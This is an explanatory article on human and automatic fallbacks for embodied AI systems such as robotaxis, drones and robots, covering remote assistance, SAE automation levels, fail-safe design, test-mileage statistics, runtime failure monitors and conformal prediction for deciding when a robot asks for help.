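# Human backup for embodied AI systems and the limits of fully autonomous operation

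## What counts as a fallback

An embodied AI system is a machine, such as a robotaxi, a delivery drone or a robot that loads a dishwasher, that senses and acts in the physical world under the control of learned software. The learned controller chooses the machine's actions, and engineers train it on data instead of writing its behaviour out as rules. They build the machine for an operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work. Sooner or later the machine meets something outside that domain or one of its parts breaks, and whatever takes over then is the fallback. It may be a person, a second computer, or a routine that brings the machine to a halt. A machine can therefore need a fallback without needing a human one, though public argument about driverless cars often treats these as the same need.

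When a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reaches roadworks with oddly placed cones, its software may be unable to tell which lane is closed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the software then sends a question to an agent in an operations centre, who can look through the car's outside cameras, rewind the video and view a 3D picture of what the sensors have picked up. The agent confirms which lane is closed or, in harder cases, proposes a path. For example, Waymo's cars do not normally enter private driveways, so an agent may have to suggest how the car can make room for a truck on a narrow street. The software checks each suggestion against what it currently detects and can reject it.

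While the question is pending, the car keeps driving itself and usually resolves the problem before an answer arrives. If it does not, it may stop. The design also has to allow for nobody answering. Gerardo Interiano (2026) told a US senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora truck must stay safe even if the remote specialist never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A stopped car either drives on by itself or waits for a roadside crew to move it by hand.

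The software has to detect a problem, the car has to get into a state it can safely stay in, help has to reach it, and then the car has to resume its trip or someone has to collect it. A car can do well at one step and badly at the next. For example, it might stop smoothly but then block a junction for half an hour.

### Momentum, and the cost of standing still

A web service that cannot handle a request returns an error message, and the user tries again. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour (about 28 metres per second) has no equivalent. If it brakes at a steady 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it needs about seven seconds and nearly 100 metres to come to rest. Something has to steer the car during that time, so if the fault is in the computer that steers, a plan to stop must also specify what will steer instead.

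A stopped car can still cause problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in junctions and live traffic lanes, and some of them blocked other Waymo cars. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, quotes the company's explanation that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally asks a person for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage also caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog. The slow answers added to the congestion because the cars waited in the road, whereas a slow chatbot only makes its user wait.

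A stationary car can do this kind of harm even when nothing is wrong with it. How much harm it does depends on where it stands and who needs to get past. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car picking up a passenger blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

### Four sources of fallback

Standards committees use "fallback" more narrowly than most people would. CCAM Taxonomy's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows an ISO specification, lists two triggers for it. Either the vehicle has left its operating domain, or a failure has impaired its ability to drive. A person then takes over the driving, or the automated system performs the less demanding task of bringing the vehicle to a safe stop.

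The narrow sense of fallback also leaves out the Waymo agent. SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the industry uses, does not count giving a car information or advice as either driving or fallback, according to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*. Under SAE's terms, a robotaxi is its own fallback and the agent only helps the trip continue. The wider sense is more useful for comparing machines in service, because a car that has stopped safely but cannot move again without advice still depends on whoever gives that advice. In the wider sense, a fallback can come from four places, which differ most in how fast they can act. The times below are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

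| Source | Within one second | Within ten seconds | Within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on board | Brakes or steers, if already watching the road | May look up from another activity and take the controls, with uneven results | Drives the rest of the trip |
| Remote person | Nothing useful in an emergency | Answers a question or suggests a path, if someone is free | Works through a complicated scene, talks to police, orders a tow |
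| Automatic stop or backup controller | Starts braking, or switches to spare hardware | Brings a car to rest in its lane or on a shoulder | Holds a car still; may fly a drone home |
| People sent to the spot | Nothing | Nothing | Arrive if they are close, then drive or tow the vehicle away |

Whatever is already in the vehicle has to handle the first second, because a remote agent cannot respond that quickly. The delay comes partly from the network but mostly from the time the agent needs to understand the scene and respond. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 7 metres in 250 milliseconds, before the agent has seen anything, and the reply still has to travel back. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, says the whole exchange takes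 "a matter of seconds" and that these requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. If a Waymo car detects that it has hit something, an alert should reach an operator in roughly a tenth of a second, but the car is designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash.

When a car can wait ten seconds for help, network delay hardly matters, but the availability of remote agents does. An agent who could answer a question about traffic cones in five seconds is no use to the fortieth car in the queue, and San Francisco had roughly this problem. Remote help is nonetheless universal in the American industry. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that all of them rely on it, mostly for advice, though Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

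For the person on board, the ten-second column covers a wide range of response times. The definition in BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), a British standards document, requires someone who can intervene within a time that suits the other activities the system permits. A designer who lets the occupant watch a film therefore has to allow more time than one who requires the occupant to watch the road, and the car has to manage by itself during that extra time.

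People sent to the scene are the slowest source of human backup and the one that rarely comes up in arguments about autonomy, perhaps because they look like ordinary breakdown service. But only they can deal with a car that will not move. Waymo tells riders that a crew will reach a stranded car "within a few minutes" and drive them on to their destination. That is plausible in a dense city zone with crews on standby, but much less so for a truck on a desert highway at night. When the supervisor of a driverless service watches from a distance, Japanese law requires the operator to designate someone to go to the scene of a crash or incident and prevent further danger.

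In practice, companies combine these sources. An automatic stop gives a remote agent the seconds needed to respond, and the agent either gets the car moving again or sends the crew.

### Who must act at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE's J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. ISO also publishes the text, which appears in iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The levels depend on who drives and who performs the fallback, though people often read them as a scale of how clever the car is. For the three levels that matter here, it is enough to know who must act when the system cannot.

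At Level 2, the fallback is the driver. The car steers and controls its speed, but the person is still responsible for driving, has to watch the road throughout, and must be ready to take over immediately, possibly without warning.

At Level 3, the fallback is still a person, but one who is allowed to stop watching. The system does all the driving inside its operating domain and issues a request when it needs to hand over. CCAM Taxonomy's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) gives the example of a system built for motorway congestion that encounters emergency crews directing traffic off at an exit after a serious crash. This is outside its domain, so it issues the request, and the person in the driver's seat takes over the driving. If the person does not respond, the car may still do something sensible, such as stopping in its lane, but the design does not rely on that being enough.

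At Level 4, the system itself must reach a safe stopped state without relying on anyone to take over. People may still help afterwards, as they do at robotaxi companies.

Whether a system is Level 3 or Level 4 depends on what its developer promises, not on a single good performance. CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback* gives the example of a system that can park itself on the shoulder when there is a clear one, and otherwise needs the human. That system is Level 3 because the automatic stop is not available in every case that calls for it. Similarly, a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver under the standard. The frameworks disagree about where the fallback person can be. SAE allows for a fallback-ready person outside the vehicle. The UN rules on automated driving recognise only one who is inside it, correctly seated, and in contact with the steering control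 before the system finishes switching off. A UN forum adopted these rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Stopping, and carrying on after a fault

The safe stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a human driver or an automated system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when the trip cannot continue. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June of that year, the definition required a stop and referred only to reducing the risk. The later wording is more accurate, since a car halted on a motorway shoulder is safer than a car driving blind but hardly at minimal risk. The UN rules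 of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. Whether a stop in a live traffic lane should qualify is in dispute.

BSI gives two examples that illustrate a useful distinction between stopping immediately and moving out of traffic first. In one, a slow city shuttle halts at once when its forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances ahead, is damaged. In the other, a car on a highway develops a minor sensor fault, so it steers to the hard shoulder, slows gently, stops and switches on its hazard lights.

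The shuttle's response is fail-safe, meaning that after a fault the machine enters a state where it can do little harm, usually by stopping. The highway car has to be fail-operational, meaning that it must keep sensing, steering and braking after a fault for long enough to reach the shoulder. Fail-safe design can be cheap, since many machines need only a spring-loaded brake that clamps when the power fails. Fail-operational design requires a second computer, a second power supply, overlapping sensors, and more than one way to steer and brake. It also requires checking that no single event can disable both the main system and its spare.

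In an earlier post, Smith (Stanford CIS, 2022) describes a case in which a car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. Its engine, brakes and steering still work, but it can no longer detect that the shoulder is empty, so it stops where it is. That may well be the best option left, but Smith still counts it as a failure of the automated system, because a system that had kept enough of its sensing could have reached the shoulder. He treats a broken driveshaft in heavy traffic differently, because no driver, human or automated, could have moved that car.

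The same choices arise outside cars. A drone that loses its radio link commonly climbs to a preset height and flies back to its take-off point. This return-to-home routine has to be fail-operational because a multirotor falls if its motors switch off. A factory robot's emergency stop can be fail-safe because a motionless arm is normally harmless, so it cuts power to the arm's motors while brakes hold the joints. A surgical robot can also freeze, but the patient still has an open wound, so the surgeon must take over and finish the operation by hand.

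## Why a learned system needs a fallback

Spare steering, second computers and staffed operations centres cost money, which a developer could instead spend on improving the learned controller. The usual case for paying for a fallback anyway rests on three premises:

1. Open environments, such as streets and family homes, keep producing situations that are absent from the training data.
2. Testing before release cannot show that rare, severe failures are rare enough.
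3. Nobody can undo physical harm.

If all three hold, a developer who relies on the learned controller alone exposes people to irreversible harm at an unknown rate. So the system needs at least one response to trouble that works even when the learned controller can't handle the situation. This conclusion rests partly on a value judgement that people should not have to bear a risk of unknown size when a fallback of reasonable cost would reduce it. The argument is weaker for small, slow machines. A robot vacuum cleaner can make mistakes for years without injuring anyone, and an off switch is probably the only fallback it needs.

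### Surprises that training leaves out

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has argued the first premise at length. People in the industry usually use "edge case" to mean something rare, but his *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses it for anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

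An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Ordinary things combine in so many ways that Koopman treats the number of edge cases as infinite for practical purposes.

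Koopman worries that rare cases form a heavy tail, meaning that each kind is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that together they carry much of the risk. Koopman (2018) gives two hypothetical examples in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and so encounters about 1,000 surprises.

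In the first case, there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. Testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, engineers fix them all. In the second case, there are 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. With the same amount of testing, almost every surprise is a new one, and testers see only about 1% of the kinds. If engineers fix all of those, the average distance between surprises grows only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

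Nobody knows how closely real roads resemble the second case, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his own slide. His arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Learned systems can generalise, and if each fix also removed 49 related kinds, the same thousand fixes would halve the rate of surprises. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) accepts that foundation models, which train on much broader data, may handle more of the rare cases, but he does not expect them to be enough on their own. Retraining can also fail on a well-known problem. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

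*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more abstract reason to expect many kinds of surprise. A space with many dimensions has exponentially many corners, so rare problems tend to differ in kind, and patching one does not fix the others. The post also notes that real tails have limits, since an insurer cannot lose more than the value of everything it covers. Similarly, a single car can injure only so many people in one crash. This limits how bad one failure can be, but there can still be a huge number of different failures.

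In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a vehicle acceptably safe. The vehicle would also need a way to detect surprises. This is hard because learned systems are often confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data.

### What test miles can show

Suppose that a car has probability p of failing in any given mile and that the miles are independent. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants confidence C that the failure rate is below p needs a clean run so long that a car with failure rate p would manage it with probability of only 1 − C:

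(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n = −ln(1 − C) / p

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per million miles, a tester needs about 3 million miles without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to the record of American drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

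This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person does, the same level of confidence requires about 435 million miles. Even a test with no deaths would show only that the cars are no worse than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to test, because deaths would be rarer.

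Less severe outcomes are much easier to test. American drivers had crashes that caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and only about 4 million miles without an injury are enough to show that a system's rate is lower. The second premise is therefore strongest for deaths and other rare disasters, and close to false for milder harm.

Fleets have grown much larger since 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total was just over 220 million in March, according to Quartz (2026), so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July. Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive that far before releasing the cars to the public, and Waymo has driven nearly all of those miles while carrying paying passengers.

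This mileage is enough to draw conclusions about serious crashes, for which Waymo's rate is far below its human benchmark. It is weaker evidence about the death rate. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, and the 275 million figure applies only if there have been no deaths. Waymo's software also changed over the several years in which the miles were driven, and strictly speaking the miles are evidence only about the versions that drove them. The national death rate is also not the right comparison, because Waymo's figures cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas, and analysts quoted by Quartz note that its cars stick to roads mapped in advance.

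A further problem with using the record as evidence about fallbacks is that Waymo's cars drove these miles with automatic stops and remote agents available. The results therefore reflect the whole combination and cannot show how the learned controller would have performed by itself.

### How much a fallback helps

Let p be the rate at which the main system fails, and let q be the probability that the fallback fails. If the two failures were independent, both systems would fail together at a rate of pq, so a fallback that fails 1% of the time would make disasters 100 times rarer.

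In practice, some events disable both. Fog can blind a camera that the main computer and its backup share, and a dead power supply can stop both computers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let b be the share of main-system failures that also knock out the fallback. In the remaining share, 1 − b, the fallback fails with probability q, which gives

joint failure rate = p(b + (1 − b)q)

With q = 1% and b = 5%, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595. Disasters become about 17 times rarer instead of 100 times. Other values of b and q give these reductions:

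| Share of failures that hit both (b) | Fallback fails 10% of the time | Fallback fails 1% of the time | Fallback fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 9-fold | 50-fold | 91-fold |
| 5% | 7-fold | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 20% | 4-fold | 5-fold | 5-fold |

When the main system and its fallback share 5% of failures, making the fallback ten times as reliable raises the gain only from 17-fold to 20-fold, and even a fallback that handled every other failure could not exceed 20-fold. Reducing the shared failures to 1% raises the gain to 50-fold with the original fallback. Past a certain point, engineers gain more by making the fallback different from the main system than by making it more reliable.

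Koopman's NASA talk describes one way to build a fallback, which he calls a doer/checker pair. The "doer" is the learned part, and nobody relies on it for safety. The "checker" is simple, conventional software that engineers can verify by established methods. Engineers give the checker a conservative description of which states are safe, and it triggers a safety response if the machine leaves them. A speed limit is easy to check because speed is easy to measure. Checking the distance from pedestrians is harder because the checker has to know where they are. If it gets that information from the same learned perception system as the doer, neither will respond to a pedestrian the system misses.

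Redundancy can also make testing practical. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They use the term "approval trap" for what happens when a developer builds a car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving it. To avoid it, they test the components separately and calculate the reliability of the whole system.

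In a simplified example from Werling and colleagues, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses nobody, another misses one pedestrian and the third misses two. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Braking fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing the same reliability by testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as many encounters.

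The calculation assumes that the sensors' misses are independent. Suppose that some condition, perhaps heavy spray from a truck, blinds all three sensors in one encounter out of 10,000. The true failure rate is then about ten times the calculated one, and there is roughly a 90% chance that the condition never occurs in the 1,000 test encounters. The calculation saves a lot of testing, but engineers must still rely partly on judgement to estimate how often the sensors fail together.

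Measuring b directly is slow. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of failures are shared, a developer would need to observe 59 main-system failures, with the fallback surviving every one. Engineers can stage failures to measure q, for instance by unplugging the main computer a thousand times. But they can stage only the failures they think of, so these tests may well miss the most damaging shared failures.

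A learned system can be less reliable when an attentive driver supervises it. Werling and colleagues explain that in a Level 2 lane-keeping system, a simple limiter can prevent violent steering and the driver can correct a gentle drift. The developer might then accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can check. From Level 3 upwards, the driver is no longer watching, so the sensors and software have to be much more reliable. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the industry's safety standards still contain assumptions from when a person supervised every vehicle.

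### Missy Cummings's case from drones

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, reaches a similar conclusion from her experience with aircraft. She flew for the US Navy for nine years, first in the A-4, whose wing surfaces she controlled directly, and later in the F-18, where a computer translated her commands. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalls that an average of one person a month died during her three years flying F-18s, always because of problems between human and machine. She says aviation learned how to introduce automation only after many deaths in the 1980s and 1990s.

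Her argument resembles Koopman's, though she emphasizes the software's lack of understanding more than the rarity of some situations. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she compares a car's AI with a language model because both use statistical reasoning to guess the next output. A car may brake suddenly for a shadow. She argues that neither system grasps the context or the unobserved factors that a person would consider, and in a car the result can be lethal.

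Drones matter to her case because they were an earlier attempt to take the person out of the vehicle. Military drones kept remote supervisors, and she says every self-driving car in service today has them too. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports her warning that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could cost lives. She also thinks cars are harder to automate than drones. In an interview on the podcast The Deep View, she explained that height gives an aircraft extra protection. A drone high above a field can usually hesitate for two seconds without hitting anything, but a car in city traffic may crash in that time.

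However, Cummings has publicly warned against remotely driven vehicles on public roads. In a Carnegie Council (2021) interview, she compared remote control to an extension cord and said that American drone operations had revealed its problems "in blood". Drones therefore support two of her claims that are in tension: the machines still need people, and a person connected by radio link is an unreliable backup.

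### Does the fallback have to be a person?

The argument so far supports a fallback that is independent of the learned controller. A brake that clamps when the power fails would qualify, and so would a simple computer that steers to the shoulder. To conclude that the fallback must be human, one needs at least one further premise:

4. Some situations call for judgement that no automatic fallback has.
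5. The law requires a person to authorise certain actions or to answer for them.
6. Some stranded machines will not move again until people come and move them.

The most disputed reason for a fallback is human judgement. Koopman thinks that human common sense is better than its reputation, and that machine learning at best imitates it unevenly. A driver who meets something entirely new can often tell that something is wrong, slow down and find a way through. Robotaxi companies pay for remote agents, so they evidently agree that people add something. Koopman goes further and says the industry has "already admitted defeat" on handling every rare event autonomously.

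But a car usually needs less judgement to stop than to get going again. Koopman himself notes that a robotaxi could be acceptably safe and still leave passengers stranded in a situation it could not handle. An automatic stop has already dealt with the immediate danger in that case, and the person keeps the service running. One exception involved a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. After hitting a pedestrian, it began another manoeuvre that was meant to improve safety and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath. The correct response depended on understanding where she was. Even so, the car needed first to stay still, which requires no human, and then to wait for somebody who could work out what had happened.

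The premise that people have better judgement than software also depends on what machines can do, which is changing quickly. A second AI model could already attempt some of the questions that remote agents answer. It would be a useful fallback only if it made different mistakes from the first, and two models trained on similar driving data may well fail in the same situations. People's errors probably overlap less with the software's, which seems a better reason to use them than generally superior judgement. This advantage shrinks when a remote agent has to judge the scene from the same rain-covered camera.

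A law can require a person to hold legal authority, as in the Japanese rule that an operator must have someone to send to a crash, but such a rule is little evidence of who can react best. A legislature can change it, and a company can be liable for a car without having an employee watch it. It is also still unclear who counts as a driver. Waymo does not regard its remote agents as drivers, but Koopman argues that anyone whose input directly causes a crash is driving in some sense.

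Of the reasons for human backup, physical recovery is the hardest to dispute today. If a driveshaft breaks, remote advice cannot move the car out of the lane. The need is modest, though, because a tow crew does not have to monitor the car or respond within seconds. A robotic tow truck might eventually do the job, but it could also break down and need recovery.

These premises are good reasons to have people available to a fleet, but much weaker reasons to make a person responsible for the first few seconds of an emergency, when a remote agent would be too slow and an occupant might not be watching.

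### Objections

Ordinary human drivers have no backup either. A driver who has a stroke on a motorway may lose control completely, yet every country licenses people to drive without a backup. Requiring one for a machine that already crashes less often looks like a double standard.

Part of the answer is that human drivers provide some of their own fallback. They often notice when they can't handle a situation and slow down, whereas engineers have to build that reaction into a machine separately. Human failures, such as a stroke at the wheel, are also mostly unrelated to each other, whereas a thousand robotaxis running the same software share its weaknesses, as San Francisco's power cut showed. The objection still has some force against a demand for near-perfect backup, because it would be odd to treat a sudden computer failure as intolerable if it were rarer than sudden illness at the wheel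 and no more likely to affect many cars at once.

Another objection is that some systems don't need a fallback, even though fallbacks reduce risk. On this view, total harm is what matters, and a learned controller might cause so little that adding a fallback would be a waste. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found that the company's robotaxis had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. If extra equipment delays a safer technology, people will die in crashes that the technology would have prevented.

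A learned controller that failed rarely enough would not need a fallback. But it is hard to show that a controller is that reliable on its own, because the good crash statistics come from cars with fallbacks. A company could switch the fallbacks off and count the crashes, but it would be experimenting on the public.

People also disagree about whether total harm is the right test. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a net reduction in harm only the starting point. Koopman and Widen add other requirements, such as not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving negligently. A fleet that saved many car occupants but regularly drove past stopped school buses would fail both requirements. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents a comparison with medicine, where a company testing a cancer drug cannot excuse a death in its trial by saying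 that people die of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

Even someone who counts only total harm should want a cheap fallback that works. An automatic stop, for example, mostly uses brakes and sensors the car already has. The objection is stronger against expensive arrangements, such as a paid employee in every vehicle, whose cost could keep a useful service off the road.

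The last objection is that human backups also make mistakes. Koopman recounts a case in San Francisco in which a remote agent told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and collided with a vehicle that had the right of way, though no one was seriously injured. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman also cites a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board in which a remote operator's mistake contributed to a robotaxi illegally passing a school bus stop. The nature of the work makes errors more likely. Researchers at NC State describe remote operators who lose concentration when nothing is happening and risk being overwhelmed when too much is. People on board have the same trouble staying attentive.

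The formula for joint failures leaves this out, because it assumes that a fallback can only help. A fuller version adds a term, h, for harm that the fallback causes when the car would otherwise have been fine:

total rate = p(b + (1 − b)q) + h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main system alone would crash once per million miles and the fallback makes crashes 17 times rarer. The car asks a person for help every 1,000 miles. If one answer in 100,000 causes a crash, these answers add one crash per 100 million miles, and the fallback makes crashes about 14 times rarer instead of 17. If one answer in 1,000 causes a crash, they add one crash per million miles, and the car would be slightly safer without the fallback.

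Companies usually reply that the software checks human advice before acting on it. This protects against a suggestion to drive into a wall, which the sensors can detect. It helps little when the software requested advice because it could not determine the colour of a traffic light. For such questions, a company has to rely on training its agents or have the car wait until the software can determine the answer. It could also have a second agent confirm the answer, but both agents would be watching the same video, so they would make some of the same mistakes.

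## How a machine detects that it needs help

A runtime monitor usually triggers the fallback. This is software that checks the machine during operation and starts the fallback when some measurement crosses a threshold. Koopman believes that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed human help.

Two robotaxis that drove into wet concrete in San Francisco are good examples. *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco* (Mihalascu, 2023) describes a Cruise car that entered a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue and went only a short distance before its front wheels sank. On 20 December 2024, a Waymo car did the same on the grounds of Laguna Honda Hospital. A witness told Mission Local (2024) that the site needed better barricades and that a human driver would never have made this mistake, though two readers replied that they knew of people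 who had.

An earlier Waymo car did better when it came to a large trench in the road, stopping short of it and then sitting in the street, according to SFist (2023). It also needed help, but it had detected the hazard and could wait safely. Koopman attributes the concrete cases to markings around the construction work that did not resemble the training data closely enough.

### What can set off a request

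The simplest monitor compares the machine's situation with the limits of its operating domain. In a car, it uses the position on a stored map, the speed, and weather data from the car's sensors or a forecast. Engineers set the limits by hand, such as barring the car from leaving the mapped area or from driving when visibility falls below a set distance. They can also write rules for particular situations, like the one that made Waymo's cars send requests to human staff about some of the dark traffic lights during San Francisco's power cut.

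Such checks work for conditions that someone listed in advance and that the machine can measure. A machine can easily look up rainfall, but not the depth of water in a particular street. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes a November storm in which Waymo suspended service only after several cars had failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. None of these checks would detect a patch of fresh concrete on a mapped street.

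Hardware self-diagnosis checks for broken parts. The main computer collects voltages, temperatures and regular status messages, and raises an alarm if a value leaves its normal range or a message arrives late. *Smart Choices* (2023), from the robotaxi developer Motional, gives a blocked sensor as one reason a car might stop and connect to a remote agent.

These checks are crude, but they can catch faults that more sophisticated software misses. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, simulated a frozen camera by feeding old video frames to a surgical robot. Each frame looked normal on its own. Their detector caught the fault in at least nine of the ten test runs, apparently because it compared the images with the movements the robot had been commanding. None of the alternatives they tested caught it in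 more than three. Huang and colleagues accept that a dedicated check may be enough for a fault this simple. However, self-diagnosis finds no fault when every sensor works but the software misreads the scene, which is probably what happened at the two construction sites.

Uncertainty and novelty scores are meant to cover situations that nobody listed in advance. Each score is a single number computed from the learned controller's camera images, internal activations or proposed actions. An uncertainty score rises when the controller assigns similar confidence to several actions, or proposes different actions when run repeatedly on the same input. A novelty score rises when the input is unlike the training data. The monitor signals that the machine needs help when the score exceeds a threshold that engineers set from past runs.

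An uncertainty score fails when the controller is confidently wrong. If it classifies wet concrete as ordinary road with 99% confidence, the score stays low. A novelty score might do better, but it could raise many false alarms, because city streets contain something unusual most days and nearly all of it is harmless. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a similar problem in Waymo cars, which could enter freeway work zones partly because they failed to recognise the zones.

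Progress monitors check only whether the task is advancing, whatever the cause of the problem. In a car, the monitor can simply track position and trigger after a set number of seconds without movement. Motional's agents step in when a car has stopped and does not resume. This kind of timer misses a machine that keeps moving without making progress. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) describes a Waymo car that drove in circles while its passenger phoned for help.

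*Sentinel*, a robot monitor presented in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), combines two checks. One measures whether the robot's successive plans agree with each other. The other uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge from video whether the task is progressing. A robot that consistently does the wrong thing passes the first check but may fail the second. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports a similar split between two signals that require less computation, one of which was better at catching rapid, jerky motion and the other at catching endless retries.

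Progress monitors are late by design. A car in wet concrete stops making progress only once its wheels have sunk.

The last source is a report from outside, such as a call from a passenger, a police officer or another driver. People can notice things that the machine cannot detect, but how soon they report them depends on their patience, and they have to know whom to call. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who sat behind two stationary Waymo cars for 50 minutes before she called the police. Even a passenger who notices a problem at once may be too late. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) describes a man whose car went through the cones and sped up.

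### A rule for when to ask

Engineers often choose thresholds by trial and error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from data and comes with a guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

Suppose that someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. These confidences may be badly wrong, so KnowNo does not take them at face value. It works as follows:

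1. Researchers collect N example situations and mark the correct option in each. This is the calibration set.
2. For each example, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little confidence.
3. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, e. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the quantile at level ⌈(N + 1)(1 − e)⌉/N, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
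4. In a new situation, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

With N = 400 and e = 0.15, (N + 1)(1 − e) is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. The quantile level is 341/400, or 0.8525, so q is the 341st-lowest score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps any option with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.12, the robot heats the plastic bowl without asking.

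The method guarantees that the options kept will include the correct one in at least 85% of new situations. If a new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%.

This argument does not require the model's confidences to be accurate, because the robot asks more questions when the model is worse. Ren and colleagues tested their method on kitchen tasks with two models, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The plans were correct 87% of the time with either model, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. The researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot in ordinary use might ask less often.

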